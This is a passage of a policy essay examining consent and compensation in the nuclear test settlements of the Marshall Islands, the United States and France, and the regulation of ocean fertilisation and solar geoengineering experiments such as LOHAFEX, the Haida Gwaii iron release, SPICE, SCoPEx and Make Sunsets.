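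Article X, titled "Espousal", fully settles all claims "past, present and future" by the Marshallese government and its citizens, so it covers illnesses that nobody had yet diagnosed and people not yet born. In international law, espousal means that a state takes up its citizens' claims as its own, which usually lets it settle them without asking the individuals concerned. Article XII ended the pending lawsuits and removed the American courts' jurisdiction over new ones.

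Article XI further protected the United States by requiring the Marshallese government to reimburse it if anyone won a claim over the tests, up to a total of $150 million, the full amount of the original payment. The Marshallese government could use the compensation fund to do so.

Article IX allowed the islands to ask the US Congress for more compensation only if new injuries came to light that nobody could reasonably have identified by 1986, and if those injuries made the agreement "manifestly inadequate". Under the same article, Congress has no obligation to pay. Article XIII keeps the agreement in force until both governments agree to change or end it.

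### What the fund could pay

The scheduled payments came to $270 million over 15 years, or $18 million a year. To pay that without touching the original $150 million, the fund had to earn 12% every year. Even if it had succeeded, US inflation would have reduced the principal's value to about $93 million in 1986 dollars by 2001.

The fund did not earn enough to cover its scheduled payments. The Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress* (2005) reports that the fund lost 15% of its value in 1987, the year of the stock market crash, and earned about $160 million by 2001. Because the payment schedule was fixed, most of the shortfall came out of the principal, which reduced later earnings. By 2005 about $4 million remained.

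The tribunal began paying for personal injuries in 1991. It copied the American scheme for people who lived near the Nevada test site and did not require claimants to prove that radiation had caused their illness. They had to show that they had lived in the islands during the tests and had a disease on the tribunal's list, which grew from 25 conditions to 35. By the end of 2004 the tribunal had awarded over $87 million to 1,917 people and paid $71.7 million of it. More than 40% of the recipients had died before receiving the full amount.

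Land claims were far larger. The Nuclear Claims Tribunal's *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2001) awarded the people of Bikini $563 million: $278 million for the loss of their atoll, $251.5 million for cleaning it up and $33.8 million for hardship in exile, which included starvation on Rongerik. The award was almost four times the size of the fund. The agreement reserved at least 75% of the fund's annual earnings for tribunal awards after the fifteenth year. If the fund had performed as planned, that would have been $13.5 million a year, and Bikini's award alone would have taken 42 years to pay, without interest. In practice, Bikini received about $2.3 million, less than half of one per cent of the award.

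The gap is partly due to generous awards. The Congressional Research Service considered the tribunal's basic method for valuing lost land reasonable, but found that the tribunal had used rents influenced by the Marshallese government, which raised the figure. For the clean-up, the tribunal used the US Environmental Protection Agency's guideline of 15 millirem a year above natural background, whereas American officials applied a limit of 100 millirem. Even half of Bikini's award would have been nearly twice the original fund, and three other atolls also had claims. By 2007 the tribunal's land awards totalled about $2.3 billion.

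The case also showed that the islanders had reason to doubt official assurances. Some Bikinians returned in the early 1970s after a limited clean-up. In 1978 medical examinations showed that they were taking in large amounts of radioactive caesium, and the United States removed them again. The lawyer defending the fund argued that they had regained the use of their land in those years. The tribunal rejected this, citing a boy who had lived there as a small child and died of lymphoma at 11. In 1983 the islands' government signed an agreement that relied on another American survey.

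### The petition to Congress and the 2024 Compact

In September 2000 the Marshallese government used Article IX to ask Congress for about $3.3 billion over 50 years. Most of this was for health care, at $45 million a year. Another $949 million was for unpaid land awards to Bikini and Enewetak.

The petition relied largely on records that the US government declassified in the early 1990s. These included the yields of the 66 tests other than Bravo. When the two governments negotiated the settlement, most of the known harm seemed to come from Bravo, and the money went mainly to four atolls. Using the new figures and stricter safety standards, experts for the islands argued that at least nine more atolls had received dangerous fallout. The petition also cited the fund's poor returns.

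In November 2004 the State Department rejected the request, with the agreement of the Departments of Energy and Defense. It argued that neither disappointing investments nor high medical costs counted as changed circumstances, that the property damage was foreseeable in 1986, and that the tribunal had paid too freely. The wording of Article IX supported the department on investments, because the article concerns injuries and not the performance of a fund. The department also had some support on fallout from a detailed 1994 survey that found the inhabited islands safe, although the Marshallese government disputed this finding.

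The islanders knew in 1983 that the tests had harmed them, but the United States held the records, since declassified, that would have shown how widely. It was the islands' trustee when it signed the settlement, and under agency law's standard of full disclosure, withholding those records made the release of claims defective, whatever the true extent of the fallout. Article IX reversed the burden by requiring the islands to show that they could not reasonably have discovered what their trustee had kept secret.

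Congress held hearings on the petition in 2005 but never granted it. The people of Bikini sued again in 2006, and the courts dismissed the case because the agreement had removed their jurisdiction. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2010.

American officials point out that the United States has spent far more than $150 million. Government estimates put all test-related spending in the islands at $520 to $550 million by 2004, about half of it in voluntary payments by Congress. Marshallese officials reply that much of this money paid for American research on radiation and did not directly help the communities.

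A renewed Compact took effect in 2024 and gives the Marshall Islands about $2.3 billion over 20 years, including $700 million for a trust fund, part of which the government can spend on communities that the tests affected. The United States presented this as aid and left the 1986 settlement in force, so the islands could obtain more money without either side deciding whether the first sum had been fair.

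### The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

Americans who lived near the Nevada test site also failed in court. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah found the government negligent for not warning them properly, but in 1987 an appeals court reversed the decision because American law protects the government from lawsuits over policy choices. Congress responded with compensation, which the Department of Justice describes as "partial restitution" in *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*.

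In the 1990 Act, known as RECA, Congress apologized "on behalf of the Nation" to the people affected and their families, and acknowledged that the government had increased their risk of illness in the interests of national security. Congress has never made a similar apology to the Marshall Islanders, although the American bombs in the Pacific had about 100 times the total yield of those exploded above ground in Nevada.

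RECA originally paid $50,000 to "downwinders", people who had lived in certain counties near the test site and later developed one of 13 cancers. Uranium miners received $100,000, and people who had taken part in tests on site received $75,000. Claimants did not have to prove that radiation had caused their illness. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials had approved 4,945 downwinder claims and denied 1,688 by the end of the 2002 fiscal year.

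Accepting the money releases the government from a person's claims. Unlike the Marshallese release, this one binds only the person or family who takes the payment, and they sign it after the illness has appeared, for a known sum. They have little to bargain with, though, because the courts had already dismissed the lawsuits they give up.

The county boundaries caused the longest dispute. In 2005 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported that people far outside the listed counties might have received larger doses than some people inside them. It recommended estimating the probability that radiation had caused each claimant's cancer, but acknowledged that few additional claims would succeed because most doses were low. Congress kept the simpler presumption, which is more generous to people in the listed counties but gives nothing to those just outside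 them. Residents of New Mexico who lived downwind of the first atomic test, in July 1945, could not claim as downwinders for the program's first 35 years.

The scheme also depended on Congress renewing it. In March 2024 the Senate voted 69 to 30 to extend and widen it, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it, and the Act expired that June. For more than a year, sick people could not file new claims. Congress revived the scheme on 3 July 2025 in a large tax and spending law.

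The new version pays downwinders $100,000. This is worth less than the original payment of $50,000 in 1990, which had the buying power of more than $120,000 in 2025. The new version covers all of New Mexico, Idaho and Utah, more uranium workers, and people who lived near nuclear waste from the early weapons programme in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply.

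The scheme still excludes downwinders in Montana and Colorado, as well as residents of Guam, an American territory that received fallout from the Pacific tests. Montana is excluded even though a 1997 National Cancer Institute study placed one of its counties among those with the highest estimated thyroid doses from the Nevada tests. Congress also offered nothing to people in other countries who breathed or ate the same fallout.

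### France's Morin law

France exploded 210 nuclear devices between 1960 and 1996, 17 in the Algerian Sahara and 193 in Polynesia. In January 2010, a law named after Hervé Morin, then defence minister, created a right to compensation. It covered people who had been in a listed place during a listed period and had a listed disease, usually a cancer. The law presumed that the tests had caused the disease unless the state's compensation committee, CIVEN, considered the risk from the tests "negligible".

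Most claims failed because of that exception. CIVEN calculated the probability that radiation had caused each claimant's illness, often with incomplete dose data or none. The Sénat's *Indemnisation des victimes des essais nucléaires menés entre 1960 et 1996* (2026) reports that only 3% of 1,216 claims led to compensation between 2010 and 2017.

Parliament removed the "negligible risk" exception in 2017 but soon adopted a dose threshold, which again allowed CIVEN to refuse a claimant who met the other conditions if it showed that the person had received less than 1 millisievert in a year. The acceptance rate after 2017 rose to 44%, and by the end of 2025 France had paid €108 million on 1,538 successful claims, an average of about €70,000. CIVEN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025) lists 575 decisions that year, of which 169 were favourable and 163 concerned people who did not meet the basic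 conditions of place, time and disease. The other 243 claimants met all three conditions but were refused under the threshold.

One millisievert is the usual legal limit on the public's yearly exposure to radiation from artificial sources, but it does not separate safe doses from unsafe ones. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the chairman reminded Dominique Laurier, a senior state radiation expert, of his earlier testimony that there is no threshold below which the risk is zero. Applying the 1-millisievert threshold also depended on the state's own estimates of past doses. In *Toxique* (2021), a book based on declassified military records, the journalist Tomas Statius and the physicist Sébastien Philippe estimated that a single test in 1974 had exposed about 110,000 people, almost the whole population of the territory, to more than 1 millisievert.

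On 13 May 2025 the minister for overseas France, Manuel Valls, defended the scheme and told members of parliament that it should compensate only cancers linked to the tests, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 30* (2025). Among people who received very low doses, the tests caused few of the cancers. The US National Academies' risk estimates imply that a dose of 1 millisievert adds at most 0.02 percentage points to a lifetime cancer risk of about 40%, so the tests would have caused fewer than one in 2,000 of the cancers in a group with that dose. Even among the Marshall Islanders, whose doses were much higher, the National Cancer Institute attributed only about one cancer in twelve to the tests.

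A compensation scheme without a dose threshold pays mostly for illnesses that radiation did not cause. The argument for such a scheme is that nobody can tell which illnesses radiation did cause. If the law requires proof, all the real victims lose their claims, and the state benefits from uncertainty that its own tests and poor records created. This is a good reason to make the state bear the cost of that uncertainty, but it doesn't mean that radiation made every recipient ill.

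### The French reform of December 2026

A parliamentary inquiry chaired by Didier Le Gac reported on 10 June 2025. Mereana Reid Arbelot, who represents French Polynesia, led the drafting as rapporteur. The inquiry concluded that "negligible risk" and then the 1 millisievert threshold had worked as budget controls that unfairly excluded victims. It wanted France to ask for forgiveness and to treat compensation as the state's full responsibility, whereas the existing system treated it as an act of national solidarity.

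Le Gac and Reid Arbelot introduced a bill that December. Both houses approved it unanimously at first reading, the Assemblée nationale in January 2026 and the Senate in May, with amendments. The government then changed its position. According to LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026), a report by the parliamentary television channel, the government tried and failed to rewrite the text on 1 December. Before the debate, the speaker, Yaël Braun-Pivet, had warned ministers against using a "blocked vote", which forces members to accept or reject the government's version as a whole. The bill passed that day.

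The new law removes the dose threshold. Anyone who meets the conditions of place, time and disease has a right to compensation, and the state can no longer rebut the presumption that the tests caused the disease. The conditions cover all of French Polynesia for the years of atmospheric testing, 1966 to 1974, but only areas close to the underground test sites for 1975 to 1998. Spouses, children and other relatives can claim for the harm they suffered themselves. The state must also repay Polynesia's social security fund for treating victims.

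The Senate committee wanted claimants to have stayed in Polynesia for at least six months during the atmospheric tests. Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026) reports that the final text tightens some residence conditions there but also reopens rejected claims.

The Senate's committee estimated the cost at about €350 million for the backlog and slightly more than €100 million a year after that. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) gives a possible total of €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years, which is about what the Senate's figures add up to over 20 years. In LABRATS's *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026), the campaign group ICAN France expects nearly 15,000 more people to qualify and the repayment to the Polynesian fund to reach almost €1 billion. At the past average of €70,000 each, 15,000 claims would cost another €1.05 billion, so the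 estimates are roughly consistent. All of them could change depending on how many people apply.

### Whether these settlements amount to consent

The first of the four questions is whether people knew the facts. An American downwinder who applies for compensation under RECA knows the diagnosis and the amount of the payment, but not whether radiation caused the illness. French claimants had to accept dose estimates from the state that had carried out the tests. The Marshallese government had the least information when it signed the broadest release of claims.

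The Marshall Islands also had little freedom to refuse the settlement, because it was part of the Compact that ended American rule. About 58% of Marshallese voters approved the Compact in a referendum in September 1983. People who wanted self-government but disliked the settlement could not vote on the two separately, and the four atolls that received most of the recognised fallout held only a small share of the votes. Palau, which belonged to the same trust territory, did delay its own compact. Its voters repeatedly failed to approve it by the required majority, mainly because it conflicted with the anti-nuclear rules in their constitution, and it took effect only in 1994. But Palau remained under American administration during those years. Marshall Islanders with lawsuits had a clearer reason to refuse, because the American court had allowed some of their main claims to go ahead in 1984.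 Many of them would probably have continued their lawsuits if they had been given a separate choice.

The French and American schemes made refusal easier because each person could decline an offer without binding anyone else. Those who refused did not necessarily have a better alternative. An American who refused had almost no chance in court, while a French claimant could challenge CIVEN's decisions before a judge.

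Official representatives spoke for the affected people in all three cases, and their authority was sometimes weak. French Polynesia's elected assembly ceded the atolls of Moruroa and Fangataufa to the French state in 1964, two years before the first test there. In July 2026 the assembly formally apologised to Polynesians for that decision, as Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Nucléaire* (2026) reported. The apology makes the 1964 vote a poor basis for claiming that Polynesians accepted the tests.

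None of the schemes gave people a say over future tests. The Marshall Islands can reopen their settlement only with American agreement, and RECA claimants depend on Congress extending the programme again after 2027. Polynesians have more regular influence because they elect three of the 577 members of the Assemblée nationale, one of whom helped to write the new law. Algerians have no such seats, and although France's 2010 law has always covered the Saharan sites, CIVEN has accepted hardly any claims from people living in Algeria, which became independent while the tests there were still going on.

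## Ocean fertilisation experiments and the rules that followed

Atmospheric nuclear testing went on for 18 years before the 1963 treaty. Governments moved much faster on ocean fertilisation, issuing their first warning about one company's plan before it had released anything. The method adds iron to the sea so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide from the air. In roughly a third of the ocean, the drifting algae near the surface have plenty of nitrogen and phosphorus but very little iron, so a small dose of iron sets off a bloom. The algae take up carbon dioxide from the water, which then absorbs more from the air. Animals and bacteria eat most of the bloom and release its carbon within weeks. Some of the carbon sinks, and what gets below about 1,000 metres stays out of the atmosphere for a century or more.

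The side effects of ocean fertilisation cross borders because water and fish move between countries. A bloom uses up nutrients that currents would have carried to other fisheries, perhaps years later. Decaying algae take oxygen from deeper water and can release nitrous oxide, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. Most iron-poor water is on the high seas, where a ship is mainly subject to the laws of the country whose flag it flies, so there is no obvious government to ask for permission.

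### Planktos and the decisions of 2008

In 2007 Planktos, a company with offices in San Francisco, Budapest and Vancouver, planned to spread 100 tons of iron particles over 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands and sell the captured carbon as credits. It told American officials that it would not use a US-flagged ship, which would have kept the work outside American dumping law. That June, scientists advising the London Convention, the 1972 treaty on dumping waste at sea, agreed a "statement of concern". It warned that commercial fertilisation carried environmental risks and had not been shown to work, according to *Planktos’s commercial ocean iron fertilization carbon-trading gambit* (2007), a release by ETC Group, which campaigned against the company. Planktos gave up the voyage in February 2008 because it had run out of money, and blamed its critics.

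Three months later, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a UN treaty that almost every country except the United States has joined, met in Bonn. They asked governments to make sure that no ocean fertilisation took place until it had an adequate scientific basis and there was a "global, transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanism". They made an exception for small research studies "within coastal waters", but only if researchers needed the data and did not sell carbon offsets. A briefing by ETC Group (2024) reproduces the text.

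Oceanographers objected that this exception was nearly useless because the water that lacks iron is mostly far from any coast. The objection had merit, but they also had an interest in protecting their own experiments. UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission assembled an expert group to advise the London Convention, and IOC (2008) describes the group's members as the chair of an ocean carbon project and four scientists then active in fertilisation research.

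In October 2008 the parties to the London Convention and its stricter successor, the 1996 London Protocol, passed their own non-binding resolution that governments should not allow any fertilisation except "legitimate scientific research". The resolution did not confine that research to the coast, so an experiment in the open ocean could meet this standard but not the other.

### LOHAFEX

The first such experiment was already being prepared. In January 2009 the German icebreaker *Polarstern* was on its way to the Scotia Sea, between South America and Antarctica, carrying a 48-member team led by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute and India's National Institute of Oceanography. The team planned to spread 20 tonnes of iron sulphate, containing roughly four to six tonnes of iron, over 300 square kilometres. Campaigners protested that this broke the Bonn decision, which Germany had supported as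 host. Schiermeier (2009) reported in *Ocean fertilization experiment suspended* that the German research ministry halted the experiment and told the Alfred Wegener Institute to commission an independent assessment of its environmental safety.

The review had to be quick because the ship was already at sea. On 26 January the institute announced, in *Polarstern expedition “LOHAFEX” can be conducted* (2009), that the research and environment ministries had obtained independent scientific and legal reviews, which found that the experiment breached neither environmental standards nor "the international law in force". The legal finding was narrow, because decisions of the CBD's parties do not bind governments in the way the treaty itself does. An experiment could go against the Bonn text and still be lawful. One government obtained the reviews and made the decision based on them, and no country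 outside the project took part.

A release on the German science news service idw (2009) reported that the bloom fixed only small amounts of carbon dioxide, which dampened hopes of storing carbon in the Southern Ocean. Diatoms, the algae that tend to sink in bulk, need silicon for their shells, and the water was short of it. Small crustaceans ate much of the algae that grew instead. The team's weekly reports, *Die Expedition ANT-XXV/3* (2009), called the patch "our garden", and the title of the last one translates as "Our garden is being grazed". Opponents of fertilisation had tried to stop the experiment, but its results are now some of their best evidence.

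### The CBD decision of 2010

In October 2010, in Nagoya, the CBD's parties extended the Bonn approach to all climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, including methods that reflect sunlight. In paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33, they invited governments to ensure that no such activity takes place until there is a science-based global control mechanism, an adequate scientific basis, and proper consideration of the environmental, social and cultural risks.

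The exception changed too. It no longer mentions coastal waters and covers small studies "in a controlled setting". These must answer a need for specific data, undergo a thorough assessment beforehand, and respect Article 3 of the treaty, which requires states to ensure that activities they control do not damage other countries or areas beyond national borders. The text does not define "controlled setting", and much of the later dispute about trials is about this phrase. A laboratory tank clearly qualifies, but it is arguable whether a patch of open sea full of instruments does.

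Campaigners call the two decisions a moratorium. The HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition against geoengineering, asked governments before the COP31 climate talks to uphold a "de facto moratorium" that in its view covers every form of marine carbon removal. The qualifier "de facto" matters because the 2010 text only "invites" governments to act and has an exception for research. But the parties have repeatedly reaffirmed it by consensus, most recently in 2024, when they also urged one another to implement it, according to ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024). A government that approved a large commercial release would be going against a position it had repeatedly endorsed, though probably not breaking a binding rule.

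### The vote in Old Massett

Old Massett is a fishing village of fewer than 1,000 people on Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off Canada's Pacific coast. Its salmon runs had been dwindling, and in February 2011 its people voted to lend $2.5 million to a local company, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation. SciTechDaily reported that the company would fertilise the ocean to feed the fish and repay the village by selling carbon credits. The company's chief scientist was Russ George, who had run Planktos.

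In the summer of 2012 a boat spread more than 100 tonnes of iron sulphate about 200 nautical miles west of the islands, at least five times the amount planned for LOHAFEX. The company's head, John Disney, said that the bloom covered 10,000 square kilometres and drew fish, birds and whales. Supporters later credited the iron with the large pink salmon runs of 2013, but salmon numbers vary widely from year to year, and one release with nothing to compare it with is not enough to establish that the iron caused those runs.

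The villagers had agreed to a loan in the hope of more fish, but it is doubtful how much else they knew about the project. The Haida Gwaii Observer's *Iron dumping project defended at Wednesday evening meeting* reports that, after a public meeting on the project, one resident said any return would be "quite a while" in coming, and one of the company's four directors told a reporter that she was not familiar with its financing. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which had dealt with the company over 20 drifting instruments, said it had been "misled" because nobody had told it about the iron.

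The village could risk its own money, and it had more at stake in the salmon than most people who later condemned it. In the terms of agency law, the villagers could authorise or ratify what the company did on their behalf. They could not do so for the Alaskan and Canadian fishing communities that depend on the same waters, or even for the other Haida, since the Council of the Haida Nation, which represents the whole people, publicly opposed the release. The vote still gave more people a say than Planktos had planned to, and it was a fair way to decide on the loan, the only part of the project that was the village's to decide.

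The Canadian government treated the release as a possible crime. Its environment ministry had told the company that depositing iron inside or outside the 200-mile limit would violate the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, except for legitimate research. The ministry received no application, and it opened an investigation on 30 August 2012, a day after hearing of a possible incident, according to Infonews' *Feds, Haida at odds over program that saw iron dust deposited*. The band replied that the work was research and complied with the law of the sea (CityNews 1130's *Feds, Haida at odds over iron dust deposited in ocean* (2012)). Officers searched the company's Vancouver office in March 2013. That month the village's chief councillor, Ken Rea, complained in an interview that officials had called the project illegal and rogue with "no evidence" (Geoengineering Monitor's *B.C. village's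 ocean fertilization experiment probed* (2013)). The company dismissed George later that year. No prosecution is publicly known.

Both sides accepted that legitimate research was allowed but disagreed over who decides what counts as research. By not applying, the company had in effect decided for itself.

### The 2013 amendment to the London Protocol

The London Protocol's parties took that decision away from the experimenter, at least on paper. On 18 October 2013 they adopted an amendment, set out in *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013) of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaty. It works as follows:

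1. It defines marine geoengineering as deliberate intervention in the sea to manipulate natural processes, where this could do harm.
2. It forbids governments to allow any such activity on a list, unless the list says that they may issue a permit. Ocean fertilisation is so far the only activity on it.
3. A fertilisation project can get a permit only if the authorities assess it as legitimate scientific research. For this they use a framework that the parties had adopted in 2010.
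4. The applicant must describe the materials, site and expected effects, undergo peer review, have the money in hand, commit to publishing the results and make no direct financial gain from the experiment.
5. If the information is too thin to predict the effects, the authorities must refuse. A permit must also include monitoring.

The amendment comes closer to prior consent than anything else in this case. A government considering a project with effects on the high seas or in another country's waters has to identify and notify the countries it might affect. Under the text, "consent should be sought from all countries with jurisdiction or interests" in the region, which is a recommendation. The government must have completed the consultation before issuing a permit, but it does not need to have obtained consent. A neighbour that objects can therefore delay a trial and embarrass its sponsors,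 but the permitting state makes the final decision.

Even these rules are not yet binding, because the amendment enters into force only when two thirds of the Protocol's parties have accepted it. The United Kingdom was the first to do so, in 2016. By January 2025, six of the 55 parties had accepted it, and 37 are needed, according to Climate Law Blog's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* lists no date of entry into force.

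Governments have been slow to ratify the amendment, probably mostly out of indifference. After Haida Gwaii there was no new release to alarm anyone, and the non-binding resolutions still applied. Disagreement about money also played a part. Companies now want to sell credits from marine carbon removal, and some governments think private investment is the only way to develop it, but the amendment bars direct economic gain from experiments. IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* reports that in October 2025 the parties drew up a plan to increase ratifications and agreed to work out a common reading of the clause on economic gain. It also notes a growing number of geoengineering activities, some of them by private companies.

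### Trials and permits in 2025 and 2026

Most of the new work does not use iron. In August 2025 the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution ran a trial called LOC-NESS in federal waters in the Gulf of Maine, adding an alkaline solution to the seawater so that it would absorb more carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the plan for more than a year and held two public comment periods totalling 75 days (ECO Magazine's *WHOI LOC-NESS Carbon Dioxide Removal Project Receives EPA Permit*). The team presented its first findings at a scientific meeting in February 2026.

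In March 2026 the EPA gave a second research permit to Carboniferous, a Houston company that wants to store plant matter on the seabed. The permit allows it to sink up to 16 tonnes of crushed sugarcane stalks in a deep, oxygen-poor basin about 168 miles off Louisiana. Hiar (2026) reported in *EPA approves ocean carbon removal test, without mentioning climate* that the agency had also removed a passage from its website about how the ocean could ease climate change. The public could still read the application, but the agency had become reluctant to state the experiment's purpose.

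In 2024 a non-profit consortium of 23 academics hoped to start iron fertilisation trials in the north-east Pacific as early as 2026, reviving a method that Scientific American described as taboo for more than a decade. The trials would cover up to 10,000 square kilometres, the same size as the area Planktos had planned to fertilise. By February 2026 members of the group were still arguing in print for trials, now over about 1,000 square kilometres. Buesseler, Bianchi and Yoon (2026), in *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials*, point out that earlier experiments were too small and too short to show whether the carbon stays down or what happens to the ecosystem. They want trials lasting more than three to six months, with stopping points set in advance with the involvement of local communities.

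Environmental groups no longer agree on marine carbon dioxide removal. The HOME Alliance wants the moratorium upheld, whereas another group of organisations accepts in *Recommendations for Responsible Assessment of Engineered Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Approaches* (2026) that the world will probably need 7 to 9 billion tonnes of carbon removal a year by mid-century, up from about 2 billion now. Among scientists, Brun, Lecerf and colleagues, including Buesseler, argue in *Three challenges to marine carbon dioxide removal* (2026) that researchers and governments must address gaps in knowledge, ecological and social risks, and inadequate governance before treating marine removal as a scalable solution.

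### Whether the rules made research more legitimate

For iron, the rules mostly made research rarer. Scientists carried out 13 iron trials at sea between 1993 and 2009, ending with LOHAFEX. The rules did not forbid more, and the 2010 framework offered a route to approval. LOHAFEX's poor result, the cost of ship time and the damage Haida Gwaii did to the field's reputation put off funders, but uncertainty about what was allowed must have contributed too. A university team that depends on public money and reputation will avoid a project its government might halt mid-voyage, whereas the Haida company went ahead two years after the Nagoya decision. Any system that relies on voluntary restraint to prevent the unilateralist's curse has this weakness, because those who comply are the ones most likely to have been careful.

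Small trials close to shore have a better record. LOC-NESS went through outside review and public comment before anyone put anything in the water, and its results are being made public. Planktos and the Haida company offered none of this, and LOHAFEX got its independent review only after the ship had sailed. The improvement is partly due to the older American dumping law under which the EPA issues permits, rather than to the rules of 2008 to 2013. A national regulator is also roughly the right body to oversee a trial whose effects fade within national waters.

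No suitable body yet exists to decide on an iron trial covering 1,000 square kilometres of open Pacific. A UN treaty on the biodiversity of the high seas took effect in January 2026 and requires impact assessments there, but it leaves the decision to the state in charge of the project. The United States has joined neither the Convention on Biological Diversity nor the London Protocol, and Canada has not accepted the Protocol's 2013 amendment. A trial that sailed from an American port would need a permit from one country, and the other countries around the north Pacific could do little more than comment.

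## Solar geoengineering experiments that were stopped or refused

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. Unlike iron fertilisation, it is not meant to take carbon out of the air.

The best-known method, stratospheric aerosol injection, imitates large volcanic eruptions. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas turned into fine droplets of sulphuric acid that scattered sunlight, and the world cooled by about half a degree Celsius over the following year. Rain does not form at that height, so the droplets stayed up for a year or two while winds spread them around the globe. Aircraft could produce the same effect by spraying sulphur dioxide or reflective particles for as long as people wanted the cooling.

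Marine cloud brightening uses a fine spray of sea salt under low clouds. Water condenses on the salt grains, so the cloud holds the same water in more, smaller droplets, which reflect more light. The effect lasts only days and is mostly regional.

Neither method stops the oceans from becoming more acidic, and both could shift rainfall. If a country ran a large programme for decades and then stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return within years.

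### Who could do it alone

*Unilateral Deployment*, an article on SRM360, an information site about sunlight reflection, puts the direct cost of a large stratospheric programme at tens of billions of dollars a year. That is far less than the cost of ending carbon emissions and within the budget of a single large state. In this case, Weitzman's free driver would be the country that wants the coolest climate.

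The main obstacles to deploying solar geoengineering are logistical and political rather than financial. A programme needs a fleet of aircraft that can carry heavy loads to high altitudes, and bases in both hemispheres, since cooling only one would push the tropical rain belt towards the other. SRM360 lists ten states with the aerospace industry to do this and argues that only the United States and China could withstand the sanctions or military threats that might follow. A Harvard researcher reached a similar conclusion in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature.

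Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, are more worried. They think many states and even some private actors could afford the technology, and that existing international law is a weak restraint. Other governments might see a solo programme as a security threat and use force to end it. These views are compatible, because a state may be able to start a programme that others won't let it continue. If others forced it to stop after many years, the warming it had masked would return.

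### The size of the experiments

The experiments that caused the disputes were tiny by comparison.

| Release | Material | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPICE (planned) | Water | About 150 litres |
| SCoPEx (planned) | Calcium carbonate | Up to 2 kg per flight |
| Make Sunsets (total disclosed to US regulators) | Sulphur dioxide | About 100 kg |
| Mount Pinatubo, 1991 | Sulphur dioxide | About 15 million tonnes |

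A deployment of one million tonnes a year would be 500 million times the size of the largest planned SCoPEx release. None of the experiments could have changed the temperature anywhere by a measurable amount. Most opponents knew this and objected instead to what the experiments might lead to.

### SPICE, 2011 to 2012

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British project involving the universities of Bristol, Cambridge and Oxford, with public research funding. The team planned to fly a balloon on a one-kilometre hose above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it. They wanted to learn how a tethered hose behaves in the wind, as a step towards a much longer one that could deliver particles to the stratosphere.

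The research council that funded the test had an independent panel review it in stages, and in September 2011 postponed it so that the team could consult more widely. ETC Group, which had campaigned against Planktos, joined dozens of other organisations in asking the government to cancel the test. Meanwhile, researchers at Cardiff University held public workshops on the project. Most participants were willing to let the hose test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere.

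The project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application on the delivery method, which people connected with the project had filed before it began. The application created a possible conflict of interest, since someone helping to decide whether the technology was worth pursuing might also profit from it. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

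### SCoPEx and the Saami Council

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have released a small plume of particles from a balloon about 20 kilometres up, then flown back through it to measure how they spread and reacted. Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019. The team first planned to fly in the American Southwest, then arranged a June 2021 launch from Kiruna, in far northern Sweden. That first flight would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles.

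In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of northern Scandinavia and Russia, wrote to the committee together with three Swedish environmental groups. They complained that the team had booked the flight without talking to the Saami, Swedish civil society or Swedish researchers. They also argued that such research must not proceed without full global consensus that the technology is acceptable.

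Consultation in Sweden could have met only the first complaint, because the second concerned the whole world's agreement. The committee addressed the first complaint and recommended in March 2021 that Harvard suspend the flight until it had engaged properly with people in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, which runs the launch site, also withdrew. Harvard never rescheduled the flight and ended the project in March 2024.

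The Saami Council could speak for the people who lived around the launch site, and its refusal counted. It had no more authority than Harvard to speak for the rest of the world and didn't claim any, but it asked Harvard to wait until the rest of the world had a say.

### Make Sunsets

In 2022 Luke Iseman, co-founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, launched two balloons in Baja California, Mexico, without seeking anyone's consent. Each carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide but no instruments to show whether it reached the stratosphere. The company then began selling "cooling credits". A $10 credit pays for one gram of sulphur dioxide, which the company says offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

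After the press reported Make Sunsets' launches in Mexico, the country's environment ministry announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments there. It complained that the company had not notified the government or local communities or obtained their consent, and cited decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity. The company moved its launches to Nevada.

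American law requires people who try to modify the weather to report it, but does not generally require them to get permission. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company Make Sunsets, which disclosed in its reply that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide in total, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. By the company's own arithmetic, that would offset the warming from 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one year, while the world emits about 40 billion tonnes annually. The company was still launching balloons in February 2026. It may run out of money before regulators stop it. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December that it had 13 months of cash left.

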